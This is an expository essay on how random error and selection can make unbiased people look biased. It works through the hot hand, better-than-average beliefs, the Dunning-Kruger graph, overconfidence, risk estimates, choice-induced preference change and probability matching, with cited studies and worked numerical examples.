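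Recent work has mostly studied other kinds of streak. *How to build your latent Markov model* (2024) fitted a model of gradually changing form to seven-metre throws in handball, which are penalty shots, and the results suggested a hot hand. In *From streaks to synergies*, Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied whole teams over six NBA seasons. Teams won 54.5 percent of the games that followed a win, which they took as a sign of momentum because they expected 50 percent without it. But good teams contribute more of the games that follow a win, because they win more often. If teams' win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points around 50 percent, the figure would be 54.5 percent without any momentum. Their comparison with shuffled results is sounder, because they shuffled each team's season separately, which keeps each team's win rate fixed. Winning streaks of six games were about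 15 percent more common than in the shuffles, though injuries and runs of weak opponents could produce the same pattern.

### Do people overestimate it?

The 1985 paper claimed both that the hot hand does not exist and that people see more of it than there is. Later evidence has overturned the first claim, so believing in a hot hand is not necessarily an illusion. It is still unclear whether people exaggerate it, because very few studies have measured beliefs and shooting in the same units.

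Gilovich and his colleagues came closest with a survey of 100 basketball fans. The fans expected a player who makes half his shots to make 61 percent after a hit and 42 percent after a miss. That 19-point difference after a single shot is larger than any corrected estimate in the table, which are all for streaks of three. The fans also expected a player who makes 70 percent of his free throws to make 74 percent of second throws after a hit and 66 percent after a miss. That 8-point difference is about four times the average effect that Lantis and Nesson measured, although they found a larger effect for second and third throws. These comparisons suggest that fans exaggerate the hot hand. However, Ritzwoller and Romano warn that answers about hypothetical players are often unreliable and that the survey's wording may have hinted at a pattern.

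The Cornell experiment also included bets. Before each shot, the shooter and an observer each chose between a high bet, which won 5 cents on a hit and lost 4 on a miss, and a low bet, which won 2 cents or lost 1. The high bet is better on average whenever the chance of a hit exceeds 50 percent. The 1985 paper concluded that the bettors could not predict the shots, but it had tested each bettor separately, with little statistical power. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *A Visible (Hot) Hand?*, reanalysed the bets and found that players shot about 7 percentage points better when a bettor had predicted a hit. This is good evidence that players can recognise when a hit is more likely, but it can't show whether they exaggerate the difference, because someone who thinks the chance is 51 percent and someone who thinks it is 90 percent will both bet high.

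The same limit applies to rankings, because a player could perfectly rank teammates by how much each improves after three hits and still believe that every improvement is five times its real size. In the Spanish experiment, players who had not watched the shooting ranked their teammates this way, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.60 with the measured improvements.

Teams act as if the hot hand matters. Scientific American reported that Tal Neiman and Yonatan Loewenstein found professionals much more likely to attempt another three-pointer after making one than after missing one, and that the two researchers thought players gave the last shot too much weight. Lantis and Nesson found that a team's expected score on its next shot drops by 0.017 points after a player makes a field goal. Teams may be overreacting to the made shot, but the defence also reacts, so the drop doesn't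 show that the shooter's team chose badly.

In a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Guy Molyneux argues that belief in a strong hot hand is still a cognitive error. Game data show very little streakiness, so the hot hand must be weak or rare, and either way it has little effect on games. Yet fans believe that nearly all athletes get hot and that anyone can see it happening. Defenders of the hot hand themselves argue that a run of hits is a poor sign that a player is hot. If so, people who act on such runs are usually making a mistake. Molyneux adds that shot selection and defence can't explain the missing effect in baseball, where a batter has little choice of task.

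Miller replied in the comments that simulations show the usual methods would miss a hot hand even if it were large and fairly frequent, so the game data are not evidence that it is small. Molyneux's baseball example is also weaker than he suggests, since Lantis and Nesson cite work by Brett Green and Jeffrey Zwiebel that found a hot hand in batting. But Miller granted that many players and coaches probably overreact to streaks, and Molyneux argues persuasively that fans are wrong to take every streak as proof of a hot hand. In the example of the player who is hot for a tenth of his shots, a fan who declared him hot after he made three in a row would be wrong about three times in four, even though the player's hot hand is real and large.

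Molyneux's argument is harder to apply to coaches and teammates. He accepts that it would fail if people could identify the athletes who consistently get hot, and the 2024 paper reports that expert observers could predict which shooters get the hottest. But this was in a controlled experiment, and nobody has shown that such knowledge helps a team win games.

Ritzwoller and Romano propose an experiment to measure the exaggeration directly. Before each shot, an observer would state the probability of a hit, and she would be paid more the closer her stated probabilities were to the results. A suitable rule is to deduct the square of the error, counting a hit as 1 and a miss as 0, because she then loses least on average by stating what she believes. If the players took enough shots, researchers could compare the average rise in her stated probabilities after a streak with the rise in the player's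 success rate.

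## Biases that random error and selection can produce

Gilovich and his colleagues missed the hot hand at Cornell because they overlooked streak selection bias and so compared their players with the wrong baseline. Other researchers have also used the wrong baseline in studies that didn't involve streaks. Random measurement error can change the result we should expect from unbiased people, and so can the selection of which people or questions to compare. Critics have made this argument about several famous biases, and it explains some much better than others.

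### Drivers who think they are above average

Most drivers think they drive better than average. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect and usually treat it as overconfidence, since only half of a group can be above the median.

Most drivers can have fewer accidents than average when "average" means the mean, because a few drivers have many accidents and raise it. Gigerenzer cites an analysis of American statistics in which about 80 percent of drivers had fewer accidents than the mean. People also define good driving differently, so a driver who prides himself on speed and one who prides himself on caution may each be right about his skill by his own standard.

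Researchers can avoid both problems by defining the skill and asking people whether they are in the top half. But Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that even then a large majority can say yes without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose half of all drivers are good and never crash, and the rest are bad and crash with probability 0.4. No driver knows at first which kind he is. After a while, all the good drivers and 60 percent of the bad ones have clean records, so 80 percent of all drivers do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a driver with a clean record is good is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. These drivers correctly conclude that they are probably in the better half, and only the 20 percent who have crashed know that they are in the worse half.

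The pattern reverses for hard tasks, where most people rate themselves below average. If half the students are good and pass a difficult exam with probability 0.4, and the other half always fail, then 80 percent of the students fail. Each student who fails has a 37.5 percent chance of being good (0.3/0.8) and should conclude that he is probably in the worse half.

Most drivers can therefore think they are probably good without being overconfident, but other figures could be evidence of overconfidence. The average stated chance of being good across all the drivers is 0.8 × 62.5 percent, or 50 percent, which is exactly the true share. If the average were 65 percent, some drivers would have to be wrong. Similarly, at most 40 percent of people can reasonably think they are more likely than not to be in the top fifth, because otherwise the average chance of being there would exceed 20 percent.

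Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, ran two experiments with easy quizzes and stricter tests of this kind. Participants placed themselves higher than any rational population would, at least if its members cared only about money. Someone who enjoys betting on himself might give the same answers without misjudging his ability. An earlier draft, *A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (2008), had reported two experiments whose data a rational model could have generated. The better-than-average effect therefore probably contains some real overconfidence, but much less than the raw majorities suggest.

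The rational explanation also works less well for experienced drivers. If the bad drivers faced the same independent risk each year, 92 percent of them would have crashed within five years, and only 54 percent of all drivers would still have clean records. *Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine 2024) describes one way misjudgements could last. When effort and ability reinforce each other, people's beliefs about their ability affect how hard they try, which affects how much they learn from the result. Rational learners can then correct overconfidence and underconfidence at different rates, and either can persist. This result is theoretical and may not apply to drivers.

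### The Dunning-Kruger graph

David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported in 1999 that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. They sorted participants into quarters by test score and plotted each quarter's average score beside its average self-assessment. The bottom quarter rated themselves far too high, while the top quarter rated themselves slightly too low. Dunning and Kruger argued that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice that they lack it.

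The main statistical objection involves regression toward the mean, which Francis Galton discovered in the 1880s. He observed that the sons of short fathers were on average taller than their fathers. The fathers of short sons were also taller, on average, than their sons, so the pattern did not show that heights were converging. Whenever two measurements are imperfectly related, people selected for an extreme value of one tend to be less extreme on the other. If both are expressed in standard deviations from the mean and their correlation is *r*, someone at *x* on the first has an expected value of *r* × *x* on the second.

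To see what this does to a self-assessment study, imagine a large simulated population whose true skill averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. Each person's test score is true skill plus random error, also with a standard deviation of 10. Each person's self-estimate is true skill plus a separate error of the same size. Nobody has any tendency to guess too high or too low. These are the averages when the people are sorted by test score:

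| Quarter | Test score | True skill | Self-estimate | Self-estimate if everyone adds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 32 | 41 | 41 | 49 |
| Second | 45 | 48 | 48 | 56 |
| Third | 55 | 52 | 52 | 60 |
| Top | 68 | 59 | 59 | 67 |

The bottom quarter seem to overestimate themselves by 9 points, even though their self-estimates are right on average, because many of them had bad luck on the test. If everyone also rates themselves 8 points too high, the bottom quarter seem to overestimate themselves by 17 points and the top quarter seem to underestimate themselves by 1, which looks a lot like the original graph. Critics proposed as early as 2002 that regression to the mean and a general tendency to overrate oneself together explain the pattern.

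The remedy is to sort people by one test and compare their self-estimates with their scores on another. In the simulated population, the bottom quarter on the first test would average 41 on the second, the same as their average self-estimate. Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala complained in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, that the typical study "double-dips" by using a single test for both purposes.

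Other critics have used a cruder simulation. According to *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), a post on Gelman's blog, Ed Nuhfer and colleagues reproduced the effect from random data in two papers in 2016 and 2017. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) describes a version with 1,154 fictional people, each given a random test score and a random self-assessment from 1 to 100. On average, people in the bottom quarter of test scores outperformed 12.5 percent of the others but had a self-assessment of 50.

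This is a good argument against reading the graph as proof that unskilled people are especially bad at judging their own ability, but a weaker one for concluding that nothing psychological is going on. The fictional people have no idea how good they are, and if their scores measured real skill, the bottom quarter would be overrating themselves by a wide margin.

Clearer Thinking, which publishes tools for better reasoning, ran simulations to find out when the pattern is real. They varied factors including the random error in people's self-estimates and how far people anchor those estimates toward the average. Such anchoring can be sensible. Suppose the test is perfect, but people's impressions of their own skill have a random error of 10 points. The best guess is then halfway between the impression and the population average of 50. The bottom quarter's true skill averages 37, and their best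 guesses average 44. This overestimate is real, since the test has no error, but they can't do better with the information they have.

Dunning and Kruger's own explanation also requires unskilled people to have worse information about themselves than skilled people do. The evidence from the 2020s is divided. PsyPost's article, by one of the researchers behind the simulation, reports that the lowest scorers were not markedly worse than others at estimating their performance. A reply to McIntosh and Della Sala in The Psychologist cites a 2021 study by Lyons and colleagues, in which the people least able to tell fake news from real showed little awareness of their failures and were the most willing to trust and share false stories. The finding about trust is partly circular, because people who trust false stories will score badly at telling them from real ones. The lack of awareness is closer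 to Dunning and Kruger's claim, but it is open to the double-dipping complaint if the researchers took both the ranking and the true score from one test. The evidence seems fairly secure for a general tendency to overrate oneself, but not for a special deficit among the unskilled.

### Sorting answers by confidence or by accuracy

In a typical study of overconfidence, participants answer general-knowledge questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther south, and say how confident they are in each answer. When they say they are 100 percent sure, they are right only about 90 percent of the time. But when researchers can calculate the correct probability and ask people to estimate it, the estimates are usually too cautious. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that both results can come from the same judgements, because researchers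 in the two kinds of study sort their data in opposite ways.

Suppose a woman has a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions and a 70 percent chance on each of another 100. She knows these chances, but one time in four she carelessly says 70 when she means 90, or 90 when she means 70.

A researcher sorts a quiz taker's answers by her stated confidence and finds 100 marked "90 percent". Of these, 75 really had a 90 percent chance of being right and 25 had a 70 percent chance, so about 85 are right, and she seems overconfident. A second researcher looks at the 100 questions on which she had a 90 percent chance of being right. Her stated confidence on these averages 85 percent, so she seems underconfident. Over the whole quiz, her confidence averages 80 percent and she gets 80 percent right.

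If someone never reports confidence above 90 or below 70 percent, her random errors pull her reports toward the middle. Real confidence scales have limits too. When people choose between two cities, the scale runs from 50 percent for a pure guess to 100 percent for certainty, so errors can only raise the report of someone who is guessing and lower the report of someone who is certain.

The two ways of sorting also explain a disagreement about the "hard–easy effect". Most researchers say people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, while Gigerenzer says the reverse. The woman fits both descriptions, because on questions where her true chance of being right is 70 percent, she says 75 on average, and when she says 70, she is right 75 percent of the time. She is overconfident on hard questions if "hard" means she is likely to get them wrong, and underconfident if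 it means she feels unsure.

Gigerenzer reports that researchers who reanalysed real data in both directions consistently attributed most or all of the pattern to regression toward the mean. The error still matters to anyone who relies on the woman's answers, because those she calls 90 percent certain are right only 85 percent of the time. To correct it, she needs to report her confidence more carefully. Teaching her to be less confident in general would only make her average confidence too low.

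Random error of this kind can't explain why people's average confidence often exceeds their overall score, typically by about 10 percentage points. The selection of questions may be the cause. For example, people asked whether New York or Rome is farther south may wrongly choose Rome because its winters are warmer. Suppose that choosing the warmer city gives the right answer for 80 of every 100 pairs, and people who use this rule are 80 percent confident. If a researcher keeps all 20 pairs for which the rule fails but only 40 of the others, these people will get 40 of 60 right, or 67 percent, and seem overconfident by 13 points. Gigerenzer and colleagues found in 1991 that the overconfidence disappeared when they drew questions at random from a defined set, such as all the large cities in a region. Juslin and colleagues later analyzed 130 studies and found almost no overconfidence in those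 with representative questions.

Gigerenzer is a party to this dispute. Moore and Healy, in *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too precise in one's beliefs. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they do the opposite. Someone who expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz and finds it very hard might guess that she got 3 and that others got 4. If everybody got 2, she has overestimated her score and underrated herself relative to others, just because she had a little more information about her own performance than about theirs.

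Moore and Healy found that excessive precision is the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence. For instance, people asked for a range that is 90 percent certain to contain the right answer tend to give one that is too narrow. Gigerenzer disputes this as well, citing studies that reversed the effect within the same person, but random scatter and trick questions explain excessive precision less easily than they explain the other two.

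### Guessing how many people die of botulism

In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. Their average estimates were too high for rare causes such as botulism and too low for common ones such as stroke. The researchers suggested that people exaggerate rare dangers because discussion makes them memorable. Others have since cited the result as a reason to distrust public fears about nuclear power.

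Ralph Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study in 2005 with 45 participants and found the same curve. They then grouped the causes of death by people's estimates instead of by the actual number of deaths. Causes that people estimated to kill 10 to 100 people a year actually killed roughly 50 to 500, so people now seemed to underestimate rare risks. Gigerenzer concludes that neither bias exists and that random error produces both curves.

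This goes too far. The simulated test-takers seemed biased because the researcher sorted them by a noisy test, but death statistics contain little error. If people's guesses about botulism deaths were scattered evenly around the truth, their average would be about right, however wide the scatter. The average was too high, so something must have pulled the guesses toward the middle, most likely uncertainty. Someone who has no idea of the number does best to guess closer to the figure for a typical cause of death, just as people with a vague impression of their own skill do best to guess closer to the average.

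People therefore do overestimate rare causes of death, at least those on this list. But the data don't support the further claim that people's fears are out of proportion because rare dangers are vivid. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare vivid and dull causes that kill equal numbers of people.

The selection of test letters may explain a related result. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of five consonants, including K, is more common as the first or the third letter of a word. Most people wrongly chose the first, and Tversky and Kahneman argued that words are easier to recall by their first letter. But all five consonants are more common in third place, which is unusual for consonants. When Gigerenzer and colleagues repeated the study with every consonant, people's judgements followed the true frequencies closely, apart from some regression toward the mean.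 How easily people could produce words with a given letter did not predict their judgements.

### Liking what one has chosen

Since the 1950s, psychologists have taught that choosing something makes people like it more. In Jack Brehm's free-choice experiment of 1956, participants rated a set of items, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated them all again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected item's rating tended to fall. Researchers call the sum of the two changes the spread. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people relieve by coming to like it less.

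Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that the experiment would show a spread even if nobody's tastes changed, because choices can reflect preferences that the first ratings did not capture. Suppose a woman values a Monet print at 8 and a Chagall at 6, but happens to rate both at 7. Offered a choice, she takes the Monet nine times out of ten. Her second ratings average 8 and 6, whichever she takes. The spread is +2 when she takes the Monet and −2 when she takes the Chagall, so the average spread is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 points.

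Chen and Risen illustrate the problem with an experiment on four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Each child chose between two stickers they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating. If A is the sticker chosen first, B the one rejected and C the third, the children took B over C only 37 percent of the time. Egan and colleagues compared this with 50 percent and concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. But a child who prefers A to B must rank the three as ABC, ACB or CAB, and B ranks above C in only one of these orders. If all orders were equally likely to begin with, the right comparison is 33 percent.

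Their general proof assumes that ratings are right on average but contain some error, and that choices depend at least partly on tastes. Suppose one item starts out rated D points above another, and call the gap between their second ratings G. The spread is G − D for people who choose the higher-rated item and D − G for people who choose the lower-rated one. The proof then has three steps:

1. With fixed tastes, G equals D on average.
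2. People who choose the higher-rated item tend to have a stronger real preference for it, so their G averages more than D, while for the others it averages less.
3. The average spread is therefore positive in both groups.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) found a mistake in the first step, which again involves regression toward the mean. If a researcher selects pairs whose ratings are D points apart, their true values are, on average, less than D apart. In one of their examples, the first item's true value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the second's is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4. If each rating is one point too high a fifth of the time and one point too low a fifth of the time, pairs rated 2 points apart will average 1.67 points apart when rated again. If people also choose against their tastes one time in ten, the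 average spread is −0.2.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi also proved that the spread is always positive when the first ratings are equal, as with the Monet and the Chagall. They agree that the design is flawed, but argue that decades of consistently positive results are still evidence of a real effect, since the artifact alone could have been positive or negative. This argument is not very strong, because most experimenters chose pairs with close ratings to create dissonance, and the artifact is positive when ratings are close.

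Chen and Risen's own experiments are better evidence of what the artifact does in practice. They asked 80 people to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, which is the usual order, and half chose after it. The average spread was 2.20 places in the usual order and 1.75 in the reversed order, which was not a significant difference. In the reversed order, the spread appeared before the choice, so the choice could not have caused it.

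In a second experiment, with 100 people, Chen and Risen made the choice matter more by promising participants the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for the usual order and 0.94 for the reversed one (p = .06). About half of the spread was therefore an artifact, and the rest may have been a real effect of choosing.

The artifact also reproduces a specific pattern that dissonance theory predicts. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated 10,000 experiments with people whose tastes never changed, and found a clear spread for hard choices and almost none for easy ones. They also point out that the spread in amnesic patients who don't remember their choices is no longer puzzling, since it also appears in people who have not yet chosen.

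Other researchers have removed the artifact by using "choices" that reveal nothing about taste. Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed nonsense strings, but participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. Johansson and colleagues (2013) misled people about which of two faces they had chosen as more attractive. Those people later chose the originally rejected faces more often and rated them as more attractive.

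Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants, which raised the corrected estimate to 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that unpublished failures had inflated it. On these figures, the effect is real, but the uncorrected estimate was about 50 percent too high.

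The effect of choice on preferences may not extend to choices about money. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) ran a large preregistered experiment in which people first chose between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or plainly worse. The researchers randomly assigned the better or worse alternative, which let them control whether people took or rejected the target without deceiving anyone. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They picked the target almost equally often whether they had previously taken or rejected it. However, the first choice was too easy to create much dissonance, so the experiment mainly shows that choosing alone is not enough to change preferences.

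Where the effect does exist, it may come from thinking done before the choice rather than from self-justification afterward. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) describes an analysis of several earlier datasets that ran the calculation backwards, treating the second ratings as the first. If the spread were pure noise, reversing the order would make no difference, but the second ratings contained more information about people's choices than the first ones did. Lee and Pezzulo suggest that people consider new information when a choice is hard. Someone might rate a chocolate bar and an orange equally for taste, think about health only when she has to pick one, and choose the orange. If she then rates the orange higher, it is because she changed her mind for a reason before she chose.

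## Why people match probabilities

Random error and selective sampling can make sensible people look biased, but they do little to explain probability matching, which means choosing each option as often as it pays off. In one simple game, a light flashes green or red, and a player earns a few cents each time she predicts the colour correctly. Each flash has a 70 percent chance of being green, regardless of earlier flashes. Many players learn roughly how often each colour appears and then predict green on about 70 percent of trials and red on about 30 percent. The alternative, maximizing, means always choosing the option most likely to pay off.

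A maximizer predicts green every time and is right 70 percent of the time. A matcher is right when she predicts green and sees green (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or predicts red and sees red (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which adds up to 58 percent. Each of her red predictions has a 30 percent chance of success instead of 70, and she makes one on 30 percent of trials, so she loses 0.3 × 40, or 12 percentage points. If the likelier colour has probability *p*, the loss is

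(1 − p)(2p − 1).

It reaches its maximum of 12.5 points when *p* is 75 percent.

Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, explain why matching puzzles economists. If two gambles offer the same prize, a rational person takes the one with the better chance of winning, and every prediction of red, the less likely colour, breaks this rule. A taste for risk does not justify matching, because when trials are independent, always predicting the more likely colour gives a better chance of reaching any target number of correct predictions than matching does. Defenders of matching therefore question whether the experimenter understands the player's situation. The player may doubt that the lights are random, or may be following a habit that works well outside the laboratory.

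### Looking for a pattern

In the standard experiment, players have to work out how the lights behave, and they may reasonably suspect a pattern. If the lights did follow a pattern, with green in seven places out of ten, a player who had learned it would predict green 70 percent of the time and always be right. On this account, people match because they are trying out possible patterns. Consistent with this, players in some older experiments maximized more when the experimenter stressed that the sequence was random. They also maximized more when the colours alternated more often than they would by chance, which makes a sequence look more random although it is less so.

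Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, tested whether matchers are better at finding a pattern when one exists. Players first predicted a random sequence, which showed who matched and who maximized. When the sequence then began to follow a pattern, the matchers were significantly more likely to find and use it.

Their two experiments also found matchers who were not looking for anything. These players repeated a prediction after a win and switched after a loss, a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift. With two colours, this means predicting the last colour shown, so a player's predictions copy the lights one step late and are 70 percent green. In one of the experiments, the players who used this shortcut had low working memory capacity, meaning they could hold less information in mind at once.

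Searching for a pattern can improve a player's total score even if it lowers accuracy at first. Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell (2020), in *Maximizing as satisficing*, adapted the task so that players made 288 predictions of a random sequence and 288 of a 12-item pattern that ran 24 times. In both halves, the likelier outcome came up about two-thirds of the time. A player who matched for the first 144 trials of a half while looking for a pattern would be right about five times in nine. Always predicting the likelier outcome would make her right six times in nine, so she would lose 16 correct predictions by searching. If she then knew the pattern, she would gain 48 over the remaining 144 trials. Searching would therefore raise her expected score if its chance of success were better than one in three.

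Koehler and James object that a player could search for patterns without matching. She sees every flash whatever she predicts, so she could predict the likelier outcome each time, still watch for patterns, and keep the 16 correct predictions she loses by matching. Pattern search explains why she watches the sequence, but not why she gives up money by matching.

But people who maximize may stop looking for patterns, so they do not necessarily understand the game better than people who match. Schulze and her colleagues compared 27 groups of three people with 81 individuals. The groups did as well as the best individuals on the half of the game that was random, but no better than the average individual on the half that had a pattern. Recordings of their discussions showed that groups tended to miss the pattern when they had accepted maximizing as good enough.

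Pattern search can also produce something close to matching less directly. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* describes a model in which players who suspect a long pattern rely on very little evidence, because they compare the present only with the few past moments that followed the same run of outcomes. A player who always chose the most common outcome from three such moments would predict green 78 percent of the time and be right 61 percent of the time.

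Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, tested whether people still match when a pattern would be of no use. They told 120 students about 40 random draws from a bag of marbles, 30 green and 10 red, and offered 50 cents for each of the next 20 draws they predicted correctly. Some students saw the first draws one by one, while others heard only the totals and so could not see a pattern. Some then predicted each new marble in turn, while others said only how many times they would guess each colour, which left them no way to use a pattern.

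These differences had no significant effect. Across all conditions, 46 students matched exactly and 14 maximized. With three-quarters of the marbles green, a maximizer would earn $7.50 on average and a matcher $6.25. In a second study of 123 students with imaginary payments, 46 matched exactly and 11 maximized. Searching for patterns may still explain some matching in the standard game, but people also match without it.

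Another result supporting pattern search did not replicate. George Wolford and colleagues reported in 2004 that players maximized more when they did a verbal memory task at the same time, presumably because it left them less capacity to look for patterns. Schulze, James and colleagues (2019), in *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, repeated the experiment with more than five times as many participants and a plan registered in advance, and found no statistically significant effect.

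### Rivals and regrowing food

Outside the laboratory, the reward for a choice often depends on what others choose. Suppose ten foragers share two patches, one of which produces 0.7 units of food a day and the other 0.3. If all ten go to the better patch, each gets 0.07. A forager who leaves gets the whole 0.3, so others have a reason to follow him. Once seven are at the better patch and three at the other, everyone gets 0.10 and nobody gains by moving. A forager who switched to the poorer patch would get 0.3/4, or 0.075, and one who switched to the better patch would get 0.7/8, or about 0.088.

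Ecologists call this split the ideal free distribution. Ellerby and Tunney (2019), in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, note that researchers have documented it in a wide range of species. The same seven foragers could visit the better patch every day, so no individual has to match. But if each forager independently goes there on seven days in ten, they still average about 0.099 units. In this environment, foragers do well by matching and would be mistaken to crowd into the better patch. This illustrates ecological rationality, the view that a strategy is rational if it fits the structure of the environment where it is used.

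In *Of matchers and maximizers*, Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015) had people choose repeatedly against simulated competitors. Matching was the best response to a competitor that imitated the player, while maximizing was the best response to one that ignored the player. Given enough trials, people learned to use the better strategy against each.

A forager with no rivals may also need to divide his time, because food grows back. Ellerby and Tunney imagine two areas of forest, one producing seven items of food a day and the other three. The forager can visit only one a day, and whatever he doesn't collect stays there. If he spends two days in the richer area, on the third day he would find seven new items there but nine in the poorer one, so he should switch. If he can take at most ten items a day, his best schedule settles into exactly seven visits to the richer area for every three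 to the poorer. He then collects ten items every day, compared with seven if he never leaves the richer area.

Ellerby and Tunney built similar regrowth into a computer foraging game. Sixty people played it for 420 rounds, and the researchers compared them with 60 people who had played the standard game. In the standard game, people who relied on intuition tended to match, while more strategic players tended to maximize. Many also reported seeing patterns, but these reports were unrelated to their choices. In the foraging game, the intuitive and strategic players made much more similar choices. This fits the idea that matching is an intuition that suits foraging and that people have to override in the standard game, though the experiment can't show that the intuition evolved for foraging.

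### When everyone shares the same luck

Natural selection could also favour matching without competition for food. *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) describes a model by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo in which a whole population faces the same risk at once. Suppose animals that live for one season nest on either low or high ground. In a dry season, each nest on low ground produces three offspring and each nest on high ground none. In a wet season, the reverse happens. Seven seasons in ten are dry.

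An animal that nests on low ground has 2.1 offspring on average, more than with any other strategy. But if all its descendants do the same, the first wet season kills the entire line. Now suppose that each animal inherits a probability *f* of choosing low ground. A large population then multiplies by 3*f* in a dry season and by 3(1 − *f*) in a wet one. These are the results after seven dry seasons and three wet ones:

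| Chance of choosing low ground | Average offspring per animal | Growth over ten seasons |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.50 | 58-fold |
| 70 percent | 1.74 | 131-fold |
| 90 percent | 1.98 | 28-fold |
| 100 percent | 2.10 | extinct |

The population grows fastest when each animal chooses low ground with a probability of exactly 70 percent, matching the odds. A matcher has 0.36 fewer expected offspring than an animal that always chooses low ground, but matching takes over because some matchers survive every season. This result depends on floods hitting all low-ground nests at once. If floods struck each nest independently, a line that always chose low ground would multiply by about 2.1 every season and outgrow the matchers.

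The model also predicts when people should not match. If the wrong choice still produced half as many offspring as the right one, a bad season could not wipe out a population, and the population that always chose the more likely option would grow fastest. Lo and his colleagues tested this by paying people to guess which of two film stars would appear on a screen. One star appeared 70 percent of the time. A correct guess earned two virtual dollars, while a wrong guess earned nothing for some players and one virtual dollar for others.

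They recruited 82 people, dropped seven who failed an attention check, and analysed the last 150 of each person's 200 guesses. As the model predicts, players who earned nothing for a wrong guess mixed their choices more (z = 2.014, one-sided p = .022). These players had twice as much to gain from each correct guess, so if people simply took more care when more was at stake, they would have mixed less.

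But the statistical evidence is fairly weak, and neither set of players behaved exactly as predicted. The difference also appeared only among the three-quarters of players who said they had used a specific strategy, which is odd if the difference comes from an inherited impulse. Some of those strategies may have been attempts to outguess the computer. Forty-four percent of players said they had found a pattern, although there was none, and these players mixed their choices more than the others.

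It is also unclear whether people have a general tendency to match at all. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (2022) reports that people matched consistently only when every option paid off equally often, so that any mixture of choices earned the same. When one option was better, people chose it more often over time. Most people ended up maximizing when they had three options, but fewer did when they had two. Even if the evolutionary explanation of the habit's origin is right, that does not make the habit useful to someone guessing film stars for money.

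### Matching as a first guess

Koehler and James think that most matching begins when people confuse how often an outcome will occur with how often to predict it. Someone who hears that a die has seven green sides and three red ones reasonably expects about seven greens in ten rolls. She then predicts green about seven times, and never thinks of predicting it every time.

Koehler and James tested this with ten pairs of cups. Each pair had one green cup and one red cup, with a dollar coin under one of them. Players knew that a roll of such a die had decided where each coin went. After choosing, but before seeing the results, they read about one player who had picked green every time and another who had picked it seven times. Over 40 percent of the matchers said that the first player's strategy was better. A separate group was asked to compare the strategies before playing, and more of them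 maximized. In the marble experiment, 18 of the 46 exact matchers also ranked maximizing higher after reading a description of it.

The same researchers also nearly eliminated matching by varying the games. Some people predicted ten plays of one game of chance, and others predicted one play each of ten different games, such as spinning a wheel or drawing a ball. The odds were always 70 to 30. With the repeated game, 38 percent of people matched exactly and 44 percent maximized. With ten different games, 3 percent matched and 70 percent maximized. A person who plays ten different games is less likely to think of them as a set that should contain seven of one result and three of another. The usual defenses of matching don't predict this difference, because neither version had a pattern to find, a rival to avoid or food that could regrow.

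Richard West and Keith Stanovich looked at who matches. In three experiments with 1,557 university students, those who maximized had higher average scores on the SAT, a college entrance test in the United States:

| Task | Matched | Maximized | Average SAT, matchers | Average SAT, maximizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a strategy for 60 rolls of a die | 168 | 150 | 1,161 | 1,215 |
| The same task with new students | 260 | 280 | 1,152 | 1,196 |
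| Predict ten shuffled cards | 264 | 133 | 1,163 | 1,202 |

The gaps are modest. A randomly chosen maximizer would outscore a randomly chosen matcher a little over six times in ten. A difference in test scores also can't prove which strategy is right, since students who do well on tests may just be better at guessing what an experimenter wants. Lo and his colleagues even found that people who had taken classes in probability and statistics mixed their choices more.

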